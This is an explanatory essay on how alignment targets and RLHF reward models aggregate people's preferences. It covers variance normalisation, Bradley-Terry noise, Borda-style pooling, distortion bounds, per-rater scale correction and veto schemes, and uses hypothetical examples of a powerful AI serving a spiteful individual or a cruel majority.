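Variance normalisation was meant to give everyone an equal say. The 2025 post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, on the online forum LessWrong, describes what might happen if a very powerful AI used this method. The AI, called VarAI, knows exactly what each of several billion people wants. It rescales their utility functions to equal variance and maximises the sum. One of these people, Bob, gives the top score to a single option and the bottom score to all the others.

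The mathematics is easy to reconstruct. If there are n options and Bob scores one of them 1 and the rest 0, his standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. Dividing by it stretches the distance between his best and worst options to

n / √(n − 1)

which is about √n when n is large. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the distance is only 2. Bob can therefore outvote about √n/2 such people, even if they all regard his favourite as the worst thing that could happen. To outvote eight billion of them he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options.

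No election has that many candidates, but a powerful AI might have far more ways to act. In the post's example, the choice of a successor AI is the only decision that matters to Bob, and the possible successors include ones in which each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. The votes of just two delegates can be set in about 10⁴⁰ ways. Ordinary people would find a great many of the possible successors almost ideal and a great many almost as bad as possible, so their rescaled scores stay small and Bob's preference prevails, whatever it is.

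The post makes the same claim about two related normalisations, one of which equalises people's average distance from their median score. Bob's median is 0 and his average distance from it is 1/n, so this normalisation stretches his scale to a length of n instead of √n. He could then outvote everyone else even when there are far fewer options.

The problem is less likely to arise when one person weighs several moral theories, the main use Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had in mind for variance normalisation. Someone deciding what to do usually considers a handful of actions. The post adds that people seldom believe in a moral theory that places value on hurting their other moral theories, whereas some people certainly want to hurt other people.

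Bob's victory depends on counting every option equally. If the AI weighted options by how likely they were to arise, and gave Bob's favourite a probability of one in a million, his scale would be about 1,000 long and he could outvote only about 500 opponents. A designer could also group successors that differ only in trivial ways. Either change would protect the eight billion, but people's influence would depend on the designer's probabilities or groupings. Hibbard's limits stop Bob more simply, because nobody can move the total by more than 1.

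Perhaps few developers want to build anything like VarAI. In a comment on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Seth Herd says the first powerful systems are much more likely to follow instructions than to serve all of humanity. The post's author replies that people could later use an instruction-following system to build one that serves all of humanity. Developers also use human preferences to train systems that follow instructions.

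### What training on choices measures

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two responses, the chance p that a rater chooses X is

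p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

which we can rearrange as

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula turns the frequency of a choice into a difference in reward. If people choose X half the time, the difference is zero, and it grows as their choices become more consistent.

Suppose Ann picks X over Y 95 per cent of the time, and Ben picks Y over X 60 per cent of the time. The formula gives a reward difference of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in favour of X for Ann and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of Y for Ben. If we add their rewards, X scores much higher than Y.

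This assumes that Ann's choices and Ben's are equally noisy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general formula with a parameter β for how reliably a person chooses what they prefer. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the better option. For two options and a utility function U, it gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (U(X) − U(Y))

People's choices determine only the product on the right. Ben may have a weak preference that he reports fairly reliably, or a strong one that he reports unreliably because he is tired or reads too quickly. If his choices are eight times as noisy as Ann's for the same strength of preference, his β is an eighth of hers, and we must multiply his difference by eight to put it on her scale.

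| | Ann's preference for X | Ben's preference for Y | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 2.94 | 0.41 | X |
| Ben eight times as noisy | 2.94 | 3.24 | Y |

Both rows fit the same data. If we set β to 1 for everybody, we use the noise in people's choices as the unit of preference.

Edgeworth similarly measured pleasure in just noticeable differences. If a just noticeable difference is one that someone detects 75 per cent of the time, it corresponds to ln 3, or 1.10, on the Bradley–Terry scale, and Ann's preference is about 2.7 times as large. If it is wrong to buy the fine wine instead of the painkiller, reward models raise the same concern. A copy editor who mildly dislikes misplaced commas, but almost never overlooks one, might choose the correct version 99 per cent of the time, a difference of 4.60. A patient torn between two explanations of a frightening diagnosis might prefer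 one of them only 70 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.85, so the editor's preference would count more than five times as much as the patient's.

Even the direction of a preference is an assumption. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that looking for the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't rule out that they are trying to get as little of what they want as possible, which would be a negative β. Nobody believes this, but the reason for rejecting it comes from something other than people's choices.

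Treating noise this way makes sense in some cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than how much they would personally benefit. If the question is which of two answers gives the right boiling point of ethanol, a rater who keeps choosing the same answer probably knows more than one who wavers, and should count for more. The method is much less suitable when raters disagree because they want different things.

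### One score for every rater

Developers usually pool everyone's choices rather than estimating separate rewards for Ann and Ben and adding them. If Ann and Ben compare X and Y equally often, X wins 67.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of ln(0.675/0.325), or 0.73, in favour of X. The result is the same whether Ben's preference is weak or his preference is strong but his choices are noisy.

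Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what a pooled score measures when there are many responses. With unlimited data, and if the model is free to give each response any score, the scores rank the responses by how often each would beat a randomly chosen rival. This is the Borda rule, a voting method. The scores fit best when the model's predicted success rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the observed one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted success rate, the scores must rank the responses by their observed success rates.

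The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers happened to include. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B. The developers then add a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and every rater prefers the original B to the copy.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
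| Copy of B | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now has the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Raters are unanimous about the spelling mistake but care very little about it, and the pooled data can't show how little. Halpern and colleagues think near-copies are a natural problem for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. The number of copies then reflects how the developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people want.

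The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. Its critics complain that this rewards blandness. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's verdict before training. The scores then depend on how many of these comparisons a response wins, and a win with 51 per cent of raters counts as much as a win with 99 per cent.

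The last stage of training can exaggerate a small difference in reward. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of X against Y by

e^(t × (r(X) − r(Y)))

where t measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. Suppose the untrained model produced X and Y equally often. With Ann and Ben's pooled difference of 0.73, the model will produce X about twice as often as Y if t is 1, and about 1,500 times as often if t is 10. Ben wanted Y more often than not, and at the higher setting he will hardly ever see it.

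### How much well-being can pooling lose?

We can test pooled training under favorable assumptions. Suppose that everyone's utilities are comparable and run from 0 to 1, and that everyone has the same β of 10. A person then chooses the best possible response over the worst in all but about one case in 22,000.

Now suppose 70 per cent of users slightly prefer X, which is worth 0.1 to them, while Y is worth nothing. The other 30 per cent get 1 from Y and nothing from X. The first group chooses X 73 per cent of the time, and the second group almost never does. Users therefore choose X in 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51 per cent, of comparisons, so X gets the higher reward. But the average user gets 0.07 from X and would have got 0.30 from Y.

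Theorists of voting call the worst ratio of this kind a method's distortion. In cases with two responses, the ratio can come as close as we like to

(β/4) / (1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2)

if we make the majority's preference weaker and adjust the size of the two groups so that X still just wins. For large values of β this is roughly β/2.

| β | How often people choose the best response over the worst | Limit of the ratio |
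|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 |
| 100 | practically always | 50 |

Choices lose the least information about the strength of preferences when they are noisy. If β is low, a person who prefers X twice as strongly as someone else chooses it with a probability about twice as far above one half, so the frequencies reflect the strength of preferences almost perfectly. If β is high, even a slight preference produces the same choice nearly every time, so each person's choices show only which option they prefer, and the pooled data amount to a majority vote.

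Noise helps only if everyone has the same amount of it, as we assumed. When everyone's choices are very noisy but some people's are noisier than others', the frequencies depend on the sum of β × (U(X) − U(Y)) over all the raters, so a person whose choices are eight times noisier than Ann's gets an eighth of her weight. Developers could correct for this if they knew each person's β, but they can't separate β from the strength of the person's preferences using choices between responses, however many they collect.

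One way to limit the loss is to choose at random. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives users, in expectation, at least half of the best possible average, because each response has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen and neither has negative value. With n responses the guarantee falls to 1/n, which is almost nothing for a language model that could produce billions of different answers.

A better alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly with pairwise preferences instead of first converting them into a reward. Halpern and colleagues report that it achieves optimal guarantees for welfare. But it can't recover strengths of preference that are missing from the choices. In the example with 70 and 30 per cent, Nash learning would also produce X, because X wins 51 per cent of the comparisons.

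### Raters who use different numbers

Developers could ask raters for scores instead of choices, but they would then meet the problem that happiness researchers have with people who use the same scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper on reward models, tries to correct for this. It describes each rater's score on a scale from 0 to 100 as

score = a × reward + b + noise

where the reward comes from one model trained on everybody's choices. The a and b differ from rater to rater, and correspond closely to the "stretcher" and the "shifter" that economists use to correct happiness ratings.

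Many raters score only a few responses, so separate estimates for each of them would be unreliable. Raj therefore pulls each estimate towards the average. If τ² is the true variation between raters and V is the uncertainty in one rater's estimate, that estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V)

and the average gets the rest. A rater with hundreds of scores keeps nearly all of their own estimate, while a rater with six may keep little of it.

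Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models. With the same a and b for everyone, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.7, and pulling the estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58 per cent over the single formula. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, the improvement was 9.66 per cent. But the method made predictions worse with two of three reward models from another family, trained to judge how coherent responses were.

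This is good evidence that raters use the scale differently, and that developers lose information by ignoring it. Developers can't fix the problem by adjusting for the group a rater belongs to. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, including age, education and politics, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in b.

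The result is weaker evidence about comparing people. Part of the improvement came from learning each rater's b, and this part appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. A smaller part came from learning a, which matters for adding up gains and losses. The model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater would prefer stayed at about 68 per cent, because rescaling a rater's scores in this way doesn't change the order of two responses.

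Suppose a developer wants to add the raters' preferences and finds that Ann's a is four times Ben's. If Ann expresses equally strong preferences with a wider range of scores, the developer should divide her differences by four. If she cares four times as much about the quality of the answers, dividing would erase a real difference. Calibration questions about the darkness of a circle could help separate these explanations, because raters have little at stake in the circle. Raj's method uses only the scores people give to responses, so it can predict Ann's scores without showing why she gives them.

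### Using only rankings

An AI could also ignore the strength of preferences and use only each person's ranking of the options. It would then need no exchange rate, and Bob's spike would be harmless because his favourite would count only as one person's first choice.

The drawback is that a narrow majority can get something it barely wants, even if this does enormous harm to everyone else. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that always picks an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything, and thought it would be mildly nice if the other 49 per cent suffered as much as possible, the AI would make them suffer that much. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would give up the idea as soon as it risked a civil war. This majority faces no such risk, because the AI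 is powerful enough to do whatever wins the vote.

One remedy is to make the outcome uncertain. In a later version of coherent extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain on the assumption that chance will settle any vote. The majority could then lose, so it has a reason to compromise. But the post points out that this rewards cruelty. If Bill wants everyone else to suffer, his delegate's vote might decide the outcome, so the other delegates will make concessions to change it. The worse the harm his delegate would vote for, the more they will offer. Ann's threat to Ben's savings paid off in the same way.

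The post argues that if the designer forbade any option that makes somebody worse off, a powerful AI would have no options left, because with billions of people, anything it could do would make somebody worse off, and so would doing nothing.

Vetoes of limited size look more promising. Suppose the AI is choosing among policies, which are complete plans for how to behave, and each of N people may strike out the policies they like least, up to just under 1/N of the total. At least one policy always survives, because together they strike out less than the whole. The persecuted 49 per cent could strike out nearly 49 per cent of the policies, which would be enough to save them if the policies persecuting them make up a smaller share.

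This method uses only each person's own ranking, and it protects minorities better than a head-to-head vote. Still, someone who would die under a policy gets no more vetoes than someone it would slightly annoy. The designer also has to decide what counts as 1/N of the policies. If the AI could persecute the minority in ten thousand slightly different ways, and the designer counted each as a separate policy, the minority might run out of vetoes before blocking them all.
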